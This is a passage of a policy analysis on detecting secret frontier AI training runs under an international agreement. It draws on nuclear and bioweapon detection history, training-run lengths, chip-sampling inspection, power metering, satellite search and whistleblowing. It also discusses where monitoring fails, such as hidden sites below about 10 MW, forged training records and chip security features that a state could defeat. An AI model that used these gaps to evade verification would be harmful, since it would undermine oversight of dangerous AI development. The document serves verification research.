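Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a trip to France. American and British leaders raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in 1990, and an American and British team toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The visitors left more suspicious, but their hosts had offered medical or defensive explanations for what the team saw. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin,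 admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Russia's military biological laboratories have stayed closed to foreign inspectors, so nobody outside has confirmed that all the work stopped.

The programme was hard to judge from outside because most of its equipment also had a civilian use. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines needs much the same tanks, filters and safety systems as one that grows them for weapons. The weapons factory needs no rare raw material like uranium, so inspectors cannot add up what went in and look for what is missing. The two factories differ in which microbe the staff grow, how much of it, and why, which satellite photographs cannot show.

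At Fordow, American, British and French officials waited until the building could only be an enrichment plant. A vaccine factory never reaches a point where it could have only one use. An AI data centre is closer to the vaccine factory, because the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

| Secret activity | Start | When others knew what it was | Detection lag | What stopped it |
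|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment | Late 1981 | June–July 1991 | About 9½ years | Bombing in January 1991, then inspectors |
| Iraq's crash plan | August 1990 | August 1995 | 5 years | Bombing in January 1991 |
| The first Soviet atomic test | 29 August 1949 | September 1949 | Less than 4 weeks | Nothing |
| The Soviet biological programme's expansion | Early 1970s | October 1989 | About 16 years | Yeltsin's order in 1992, never fully confirmed |

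A defector ended two of these lags, and a third ended only because Iraq had lost a war and had to admit inspectors.

### How accurate are intelligence estimates?

These cases were famous failures, so they are weak evidence of how often intelligence agencies are wrong. A few researchers have tried to measure that by comparing past estimates with what happened. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American failures to predict nuclear programmes, finds that the United States overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated that of others.

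The answer also depends on what the agencies were predicting. American estimates of how many countries would get the bomb have tended to be too high. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Analysts often looked at what a country could build and gave too little weight to whether it wanted to.

Politics can also affect intelligence estimates. Compared with figures that became available after the Cold War, American estimates of the size of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces were higher under more hawkish presidents. One possible reason is that analysts worried about their careers and told presidents what those presidents already believed.

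Predictions seem to have improved over time. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* scores testable assessments country by country and examines several possible reasons for the improvement. But a good average would be of limited use to a government facing one secret programme, because an agency can be right about the many countries that are not building a bomb and still miss one that is.

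Twelve years after the 1991 war, governments made the opposite mistake about Iraq and believed in a nuclear programme that did not exist. Inspectors had left the country in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. Without them, Baute writes, people took the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence at face value. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, though it wanted more time to finish its work. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, and the search that followed found nothing to contradict the agency. Governments were probably readier to believe in this programme because they had missed a real one in the 1980s. The 2003 mistake helps explain why Bush wanted so much proof about the Syrian reactor.

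### Programmes that nobody found

Averages of past detection lags leave out programmes that are still secret, whose lags are still growing. They therefore probably understate how long a typical secret programme stays hidden. The size of the error depends on how many programmes are still secret, which is unknown.

Programmes that end quietly can also disappear from the record, as South Africa's nearly did. The country built nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and announced this only in 1993. Kelley reports that IAEA inspectors regularly visited three of its nuclear facilities during the weapons programme but never found any weapons activity, because there was none at those sites. South Africa had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not have to show inspectors its other facilities.

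American intelligence knew about some of the South African sites, but much of what outsiders now know about the programme comes from South Africa's decision to declare its past work and invite inspectors in. The IAEA understood the main facts within six months. Even with that cooperation, the agency did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

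## How long a frontier training run takes

OpenAI took about three months to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and some developers have since trained smaller models in one or two months. By comparison, Iraq's leaders gave their scientists six months in August 1990 to make a bomb from fuel the country already had. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor six months after learning what it was. A response that slow would have come too late to stop any of these training runs, even if someone had discovered them on the first day.

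### Which run lengths are public

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined. Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, took up to about 90 days.

Some developers of newer models have published their own figures. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on its open model, gives about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on up to 1,024 H100s. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, took about 47 of those days.

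Arcee AI, an American start-up, pretrained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Its technology chief told VentureBeat that this took 33 days and would probably have taken two to three months on the previous generation of chips.

Other developers publish chip-hours, so a run's length can be calculated only if the number of chips is also known. Meta reported 5.0 million H100-hours for Llama 4 Scout and 2.38 million for Llama 4 Maverick, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). On 10,000 H100s, those runs would have taken about 21 and 10 days.

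| Model | Released | Chips | Length | Where the length comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 25,000 A100s | 90–100 days | Leaked data |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | H100s | Up to about 90 days | Outside estimate |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 10,000 H100s (assumed) | About 21 days | Calculated from disclosed chip-hours |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 2025 | Up to 1,024 H100s | 56 days, including 47 of pretraining | Developer |
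| Trinity Large | 2026 | 2,048 B300s | 33 days of pretraining | Developer |

There appears to be no public figure for how long the most capable closed models of 2026 took to train. Developers of openly available models often leave out the training time too. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases of such models. Only two met their standard for disclosing how long development took, and only two met it for the computation used in the final run. The standard was strict, and some of the others had published partial figures.

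Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year among 38 of the largest language models released since 2020. Epoch expected training runs to reach nine months around 2027. On that trend, a frontier model released at the end of 2026 would take seven or eight months to train, more than twice as long as any run in the table. The disclosed runs of 2025 and 2026 come mostly from small developers, so they don't show whether the largest companies have followed the trend.

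### Turning operations into days

A training run's length is its total FLOP divided by the combined speed its chips achieve in practice. The times below again assume 40% utilisation, meaning each H100 averages 40% of its peak speed.

| Size of run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 500,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP (about GPT-4) | 58 days | 6 days | 28 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (about Grok 4) | 4 years | 145 days | 29 days |
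| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 58 days |

The training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, was the largest that Epoch AI knew of in 2026. Epoch lists the largest known data centre, an Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, as having computing power equal to about 700,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that site could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 41 days. A project with 10,000 H100s would need eight years for the same run, which would give other governments far longer to discover it.

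The sizes of past runs are uncertain too. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates the computation from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that large, a run estimated at 60 days could have taken anywhere from 27 to 132 days.

The assumed 40% is also rather optimistic. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token. Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters and trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main phase, so that phase took about 10^24 operations. Based on the number of chips and days its developers report, each H100 averaged about 30% of its peak speed, counting time lost to interruptions.

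Trinity Large had lower utilisation, only around 11% if a B300 is about twice as fast as an H100. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). It trained on 17 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. This approximation leaves out some of the work, so true utilisation was somewhat higher for both models. At 20% utilisation, every training time in the table above would double.

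Adding chips also stops speeding up training at some point. A model learns in steps that must run one after another, each adjusting its parameters after processing a batch of text. More chips can share a larger batch, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns little more per step. The Trinity developers chose a training method partly because it works well with larger batches. Because of this limit, the table's 28 hours for a GPT-4-sized run on 500,000 chips is probably too short.

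A data centre can avoid this problem by doing several runs side by side. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. A run of that size took OpenAI about three months in 2022, but by the end of 2025 it needed only a small share of a large data centre's monthly capacity.

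### Why a run longer than about a year rarely pays

Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who starts training later can do more with each day of training. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this to calculate a maximum useful length for a training run. It models a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a deadline T and must choose a start date S.

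Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve at a yearly rate g, compounded continuously. A run that starts at S then achieves an amount of useful computation proportional to:

e^(gS) × (T − S)

Waiting to start raises the first factor and shrinks the second. Their product is largest when T − S = 1/g, so the best length for a training run depends only on how fast the technology improves.

In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues put the annual growth rate at 0.281 for chips and 0.541 for algorithms. The best length for a training run, in years, is 1 divided by the sum of these rates, 0.822, which gives 1.22 years, or between 14 and 15 months. Epoch repeated the calculation in 2025, assuming that chips improved by 1.35 times a year for the same money and algorithms by 3 times. The natural logarithms of those numbers, 0.30 and 1.10, add up to 1.40, so the best length fell to 8.6 months, with a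 range of 6.1 to 14.2.

Nearly all of that change came from a new assumption about how fast algorithms improve. The 2022 figure relied on a study that found image-recognition programs had become 44 times more efficient over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. Sevilla and colleagues called this their biggest uncertainty and suspected that some algorithms were improving faster. If Epoch had updated only the figure for chips, the limit would still have been more than 14 months.

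Suppose a developer has 18 months until its deadline. It could start at once and train for all 18 months with today's methods. On the 2025 assumptions, it would get about 40% more useful computation by waiting a little over nine months and then training for the remaining 8.6 months.

Algorithms may now be improving faster than Epoch assumed. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a training method that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model, a leading open one, at predicting unfamiliar text, using about a fiftieth of the computation. A single company's advance doesn't give a yearly rate for the whole field. But if algorithms became 6 times more efficient each year, the top of Epoch's range, the limit would fall below six months.

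Developers don't seem to choose run lengths the way this model assumes. A 2023 comparison with 95 past training runs found that the longest lasted six months, which is within almost all of the published limits. But the chips were on average about two and a half years old, and shorter runs did not use better chips. New generations of chips arrive only every year or two, so waiting a few months often doesn't get developers better hardware. They can also keep using their chips after a run ends, which makes buying them late less wasteful than the model implies.

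Epoch replied that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the drawbacks of a late release. It still expected about a year to be the upper limit in practice, as long as chips and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace. That seems reasonable, because a developer that trains for two years would probably finish with an outdated model whether or not it had done the calculation.

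### Does the limit apply to a secret project?

A secret project might be unable to buy newer chips, particularly if other countries track chip sales. It would then gain only better algorithms by waiting. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year, the limit becomes 1/1.10 years, or about 11 months. Epoch's range of 2 to 6 times a year gives limits of about 17 months down to 7.

A state might also care less about having the best model by a deadline than about reaching a particular level of ability as soon as possible. The answer turns out to be the same. If a run would take L years with today's algorithms, a project that waits S years finishes at:

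S + L × e^(−gS)

A project finishes earliest if it starts training when the run would take 1/g, or about 10.9 months. A project that would need 24 months today could wait about 8.6 months for better algorithms and then train for 10.9, finishing after 19.5 months. A project that would need less than 10.9 months today would finish earliest by starting immediately.

The limit depends on the project being able to use new algorithms. It could use those that other researchers publish, but not those that companies keep secret. If an agreement slowed AI research everywhere, g would fall and the maximum useful length would rise. If progress stopped, there would be no limit, and a state with few chips could keep training for years.

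A secret run could therefore last more than a year, but mostly if the project had few chips and little access to new ideas. A project with more of both would probably finish within a year. If the response took as long as Israel's did, even an 11-month run would have to be discovered in its first five months to be stopped.

### The work before and after the final run

Before a final run, developers test ideas on smaller models, prepare data and train models that they never release. This work takes far more computing than the final run, according to a comparison of OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

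The Chinese companies had disclosed what they spent on computing for research and development when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final training runs from the FLOP used, the probable utilisation and the hourly price of chips. They matched each period's spending to models released about three months later. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate by Epoch.

| Company | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
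|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The estimates have wide margins of error. For example, MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, although that calculation removes the video models from the final runs while leaving the research behind them in the total. The shares also measure spending, and because experiments often leave chips idle, final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed.

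Spending is still a fair guide to how long a project would occupy its chips. If a 58-day final run accounted for 9.6% of the chip time, the whole project would take about 600 days on the same chips, or about 260 days if the run accounted for 22.6%. The comparison is rough because companies explore many ideas and products that a state with one goal could skip.

A state that is behind could also save time by copying. Denain and Wu point out that a follower needs fewer experiments because it can learn from publications and rumours or train on a leading model's output. MiniMax, which Anthropic says extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, fits this account. Z.ai doesn't, because it was also behind the leaders but spent about as small a share on final runs as OpenAI did. Three companies are too few to settle the question. A state trying to go beyond the best existing models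 would have nobody to copy, so it would need more experiments.

Trinity Large shows what this work involves. Its developers first trained two smaller models on 10 trillion tokens each to check the data, design and equipment. Together they took nearly a fifth as much computation as the large model, by the six-operations approximation. The first attempts at the large model were unstable. A model of this kind sends each token to a few specialised parts, and the developers had to invent a new way of spreading tokens evenly among them. They also used more than 8 trillion tokens of text written by other AI models. The 33-day run was part of a six-month effort that produced four models.

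After pretraining, models usually go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that earned high scores. The chips spend much of their time generating attempts, so utilisation is lower than in pretraining. Olmo 3's developers spent about nine days on this and other post-training, which they repeated with different settings to see what worked. The final reinforcement learning took about five days, at least one of which they lost to technical problems. After releasing the model, they continued their best run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced a better model.

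How much of the preparation time counts toward the warning margin depends on what an agreement forbids. A state could do most of the preparation openly if the agreement allowed small experiments, and hide only the last few weeks or months. If the agreement banned them too, a state starting from nothing might have to hide its work for a year or more before the final run began.

### Starting from a model that already exists

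A state can start from an existing model. It may already have a capable one, and it can download others because some developers publish their models' parameters, also called weights. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best of these open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October.

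Adapting an existing model can take very little computing. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages made by continuing the pretraining of an existing model and then post-training it. The recorded stages took about 53,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s, or a little over two days on 1,000 of them. Llama 4 Scout took almost a hundred times as many chip-hours. The 53,000 hours leave out tests, failed attempts and abandoned experiments. The developers wanted a model that was good at Indian languages, which is easier than making the most capable model in the world.

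Leading companies have also made large advances by improving models they had already pretrained. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, on a model at least as capable as its existing GPT-4o. Transformer reports that GPT-5 used less computation in pretraining than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that post-training could bring similar gains much more cheaply. That advantage was already shrinking in 2025, as companies' spending on post-training approached their spending on pretraining.

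Starting from an existing model is like starting from Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium, because much of the work is already done. Engineers can calculate how much more enrichment the uranium needs for a bomb, but no one knows in advance how much more training would give a model a particular dangerous ability, or whether any amount would be enough. Developers might succeed after a few days of reinforcement learning, or find after months that they need a larger model.

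A project that starts from an existing model may also have much of the computation left to do. If the goal required a run of 10^27 FLOP, a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would represent only 2% of it, and the project would be closer to starting with natural uranium. A model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would represent half, and the other half would take about 145 days on 100,000 H100s. That estimate assumes the project could continue training the old model, which might be too small or too dated to be worth it.

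Weights are also much harder to control than uranium. Iran's 60% stock was a few hundred kilograms that inspectors could weigh, and Iran could have used each kilogram only once. Anyone can copy published weights, and the developer can't take them back. Many states could start from the same model at the same time, but each would need its own enriched uranium.

A published model is also ready to use, whereas enriched uranium still has to go into a weapon. If the model already has the ability that worries other governments, the final stage takes no time. If the ability requires only more post-training, the final stage could take days or weeks. Training a new and much larger model would probably take months. To estimate how long a secret project needs, other governments would have to know which model it started from and how many chips it had.

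## Whether a secret run would be noticed: known data centres and hidden ones

Other governments can count a state's chips more easily than they can discover which model it starts training from, because chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. But the buildings reveal little about what the chips are computing. If a state carries out a forbidden run in a known data centre, other governments have only the weeks or months of training in which to notice it. They could also detect a hidden data centre while it is being built, but they would have to find the site.

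### What a known data centre gives away

Forbidden training looks much like permitted training because, as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, both use the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data. Satellite pictures add little. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the main sign of activity at a finished data centre may be parked vehicles, which show only that staff are probably there. Outsiders may also not know which company is using a data centre, because AI companies rent computing power and sometimes keep the deals secret, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

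Spying could reveal some of what a rival's data centres compute. But in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that hacking and human agents could keep a government reliably informed of all of it.

Electricity use is more revealing. During training, chips alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The cycle repeats about once a second, and a meter can detect it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe clamped around a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. The cycle is harder to detect with a meter for the whole building, but such a meter is easier to install and protect from tampering.

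Even with 97% accuracy, 10,000 readings from chips that were not training would produce about 300 false alarms, assuming the errors fell evenly on training and other work. A meter also can't show whether the training it detects is allowed, except at a site where the agreement permits no training at all. Anywhere else, inspectors would need evidence about the computation itself.

### Catching a run by sampling chips

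Shavit's scheme would give inspectors that evidence without making them examine every chip. It has five steps:

1. Governments keep a register of every advanced AI chip and its owner, starting at the factory. In 2023 the world had fewer than two dozen plants that could make such chips.
2. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. The owner stores this snapshot, and the software records a short digital fingerprint of it.
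3. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register. They visit the chips or have them sent to a neutral site, where they check the serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for tampering.
5. The owner produces the training record behind each fingerprint. Inspectors rerun short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust, to check that the record is genuine. The record then shows how large the run was and whether it broke a rule.

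The weights on one chip can reveal a training run that used thousands of others, because any other training is extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same weights. Refusing to cooperate also makes a chip owner look guilty.

Here is a simple example. A state has declared 1 million chips and secretly uses 100,000 of them for a run it should have declared. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. After 30 days, about 95% of the chips in the run hold at least one snapshot (1 − e^(−3)). A chip picked at random therefore has a 9.5% chance of holding evidence. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one such chip, inspectors need a sample of size s, where:

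s ≥ ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.095) ≈ 23.1

Inspecting 24 chips out of a million would be enough. The required sample grows as the run's share of the chips shrinks:

| Chips used in the secret run, out of 1 million | Chips to inspect for a 90% chance of detection after 30 days |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 242 |
| 1,000 | 2,423 |

A state gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then get more chances to detect the run. On 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier. Inspectors checking only 24 chips a month would have about a 20% chance of detecting it each month, which adds up to about 50% over the first three months and roughly 90% over the whole run.

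The same run on 100,000 H100s would take 29 days, so a check on day 30 would come too late. Weekly checks would need to sample 45 chips each time, because fewer chips would have saved a snapshot after seven days. That is about eight times as many inspections a year, but inspectors would have a 90% chance of picking a chip with evidence on day 7. They would then have 22 days to examine it and respond.

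If the agreement limits only a run's size, a snapshot taken before the run reaches the limit can't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped in time. Shavit therefore calculates the odds of detection for runs that reach at least twice the limit. To catch a run before it crosses the limit, he suggests that inspectors sample continuously and base their sampling on a lower threshold. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP and the threshold were a quarter of that, the calculated odds would apply once a run reached 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the limit. The agreement would also have to require states to declare runs above the lower threshold, so that an early snapshot of an undeclared run would be evidence of a violation.

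Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors worldwide would have a 90% chance of detecting any run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. That is slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Inspectors could meet this standard and still detect a run too late to stop it, which is also true of the IAEA's detection goals. The estimate assumed 10 million chips, but Epoch AI has since counted 20.2 million, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would reduce the number needed by about nine-tenths.

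The sampling works in theory, but other parts of the scheme don't exist yet. Nobody has a proven way to tell a genuine training record from a forged one, and researchers have defeated some early methods. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell which chips should be saving snapshots. Until someone finds one, owners would have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

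The chips may not be trustworthy either. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think the security features in current and next-generation chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, their working paper from the research organisation RAND, puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

### What inspectors could use now

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. The various methods would become available at different times:

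| Method | When it could be ready | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Immediately, if the state lets them in | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work | With relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Monitoring devices added to existing equipment | Perhaps several months of focused effort | Harack and colleagues |
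| New security features inside chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |

The estimate of several months looks optimistic. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one version of such a device, before anyone installs it. Accurate monitoring might take one device for every chip, according to Baker and colleagues, which would mean making and fitting millions of them. They expect that a capable state could get around both kinds of hardware until researchers make substantial progress. Methods for monitoring known sites were still incomplete in July 2026, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That study comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on dangers from AI.

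If governments signed an agreement now, inspectors could quickly learn whether chips were leaving a data centre, but not whether the chips inside were training a forbidden model. Preventing such training might be easier than detecting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, which takes little communication outside the group, but could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. The limits would also block permitted large runs on those chips, so they suit an agreement that bans nearly all large-scale training better than one that allows some.

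Permanent inspectors would shorten the detection lag too. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Inspectors living near a data centre could notice disconnected cameras or moved chips within a day. They would still need better tools to see what the chips were doing.

Baker and colleagues warn that a state intent on cheating will do so wherever it is least likely to get caught. Close inspection of known data centres would therefore make a hidden one more attractive, even though it would take longer to build.

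### Searching for data centres from outside

Epoch AI runs a public catalogue of large data centres. Its researchers start with news reports, building permits and company documents, then check the sites in satellite images. Cooling equipment is their main clue, because a large AI data centre produces so much heat that the machinery spreads across the roof or the surrounding ground. They count the cooling units and fans to estimate the site's power use, then use that to estimate its computing power. The actual cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice their estimate.

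By November 2025, Epoch's catalogue covered about 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. That share of the 20.2 million chips Epoch counted would be about 3 million. Epoch had concentrated on the largest data centres, mostly in the United States, whose owners often announced them, so the 15% does not measure how often it would find a hidden site. It expects to have missed many sites below 100 megawatts (MW).

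The Federation of American Scientists tested what images can add by following a 100 MW data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from 3 May 2024, more than five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

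The Federation's other case was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI has about 200,000 chips. Epoch estimated from the cooling equipment that it uses 200–500 MW, a range that includes the published figure of 300 MW. The Federation says xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines to power the site, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

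In both cases the analysts knew where to look. The Federation thinks publicly available images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because many of the buildings look like any other large industrial site.

Software might do better. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, when tested on known data centres, it recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are a small sample, and the program's value in searching a whole country would also depend on how often it mistook other buildings for data centres. If it misclassified 1% of a million other buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to check.

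### How small a site can escape notice

A site of 10 MW can run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of that size if nobody was trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below it. The reason is mainly cooling:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
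| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning |

Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady demand of 10 MW stands out to a power company, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can also draw that much. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325, so inspectors with access to the records could compile a manageable list of sites to visit. A 0.1 MW data centre would be one among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

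If a state is hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect sites at the upper end to be difficult to hide. This range is a judgement, not a measurement. They say that researchers have barely studied deliberate hiding, and that their figure of 10,000 rests on Clymer's analysis alone. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than the public can.

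Whether a hidden site matters depends on the limit governments choose. Proposed bans start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach the lowest of these limits in about three days and the highest in about eight years. A strict limit would therefore be hard to enforce against small hidden sites. A loose one would give inspectors years to find them, but governments would have to tighten it as algorithms improved.

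### How soon anyone would find a new site

These studies measure whether someone can find a site, and seldom how soon. Construction times give some idea of how long outsiders would have.

Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to completion, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Khazna first promised to finish its Ajman data centre within 15 months, then delayed the first phase to December 2026, 26 months after announcing the project. xAI says it built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, inside a former appliance factory.

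Suppose a state builds a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and immediately starts a run the size of Grok 4's, which would take about 145 days. If responding took six months, as it took Israel in 2007, others would have to discover the site by the dates in the last row:

| | At the pace of Colossus | At the usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4 months | 18–30 months |
| Training run | 5 months | 5 months |
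| Total time until the model exists | 9 months | 23–35 months |
| Latest useful discovery, counted from the start of construction | About 3 months | 17–29 months |

If a hidden project moved as fast as xAI's Colossus, outsiders would have to discover it before the building was finished. A hidden project would probably be slower, because xAI built in the open and could order whatever it needed, and a state would probably run months of experiments before its final run. But if the state already had a suitable building, as North Korea did at Yongbyon, outsiders might see very little of the work.

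Satellites could photograph a site often enough to catch its construction. The public images of Ajman in the Federation's study are up to 164 days apart, which is longer than the 122 days xAI spent building, but anyone willing to pay could have bought more images. Clouds can cause delays, and a government would have to know which of many building sites to watch.

Recognising the site is likely to take longer than photographing it, because cooling equipment, the best clue that a building is a data centre, appears near the end of construction. The Federation lists the usual stages as clearing the ground, planning the halls, laying the foundations, building the steel frame, roof and outer walls, installing cooling and electrical equipment, and testing. Analysts could watch a building go up for months without knowing what it was for, much as at Fordow and al-Kibar.

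Heat might give another clue once the chips are running. A commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026 can show details about 3.5 metres across, and the Federation suggests trying such images on working data centres. However, detecting a run at that stage would leave no more than the length of the run to respond.

### Following the chips

Missing chips could give earlier warning than a suspicious building, because a state needs the chips before it can train anything. Spreading a run over many sites makes it harder to find by searching for one large site, but doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs.

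Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, though this doesn't show where the chips are. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That is ten times the size of the site in the example above, and estimates of hidden computing such as the AI Futures Project's fall well within that limit.

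With a complete register, inspectors could look for missing chips by sampling, just as they would look for a forbidden run. If 100,000 of 20.2 million registered chips had disappeared, inspectors who asked owners to produce 464 randomly chosen chips would have a 90% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If 10,000 had disappeared, they would need to ask for about 4,650. An international inspectorate could easily check that many. Setting up the register would be harder, because it would have to include millions of chips already sold.

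The detection lag would then depend mostly on how often inspectors checked. If they took a large enough sample once a year, missing chips would go unnoticed for about six months on average. Monthly sampling would cut that to about two weeks. An owner could claim that the chips had broken or been lost, and investigating the claim would take more time. Even so, inspectors could be asking questions before a hidden data centre was finished, which might not be possible if they relied on satellite images.

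### People who might talk

Satellites and chip registers would miss much of the early research. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. At that stage, the only warning may come from the people doing the work.

A large project involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors developers had named: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. A secret project would presumably use fewer people and vet them more carefully.

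A large staff doesn't guarantee an early leak. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the project in any year, independently of the others. A project with 287 people would have about a 13% chance of exposure within six months, and one with 1,254 people about 47%. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that the chance per person can be much lower. Even if Biopreparat employed an average of only 10,000 people, they did about 160,000 person-years of work over roughly sixteen years of secrecy before Vladimir Pasechnik defected.

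Soviet scientists could not easily leave the country, and nobody had set up a safe way for them to report a violation. An AI agreement could make both leaving and reporting easier. Scher suggests anonymous channels, financial rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff at chemical plants. Baker and colleagues list these methods among the quickest to set up but call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the secret run and how loyal they are.

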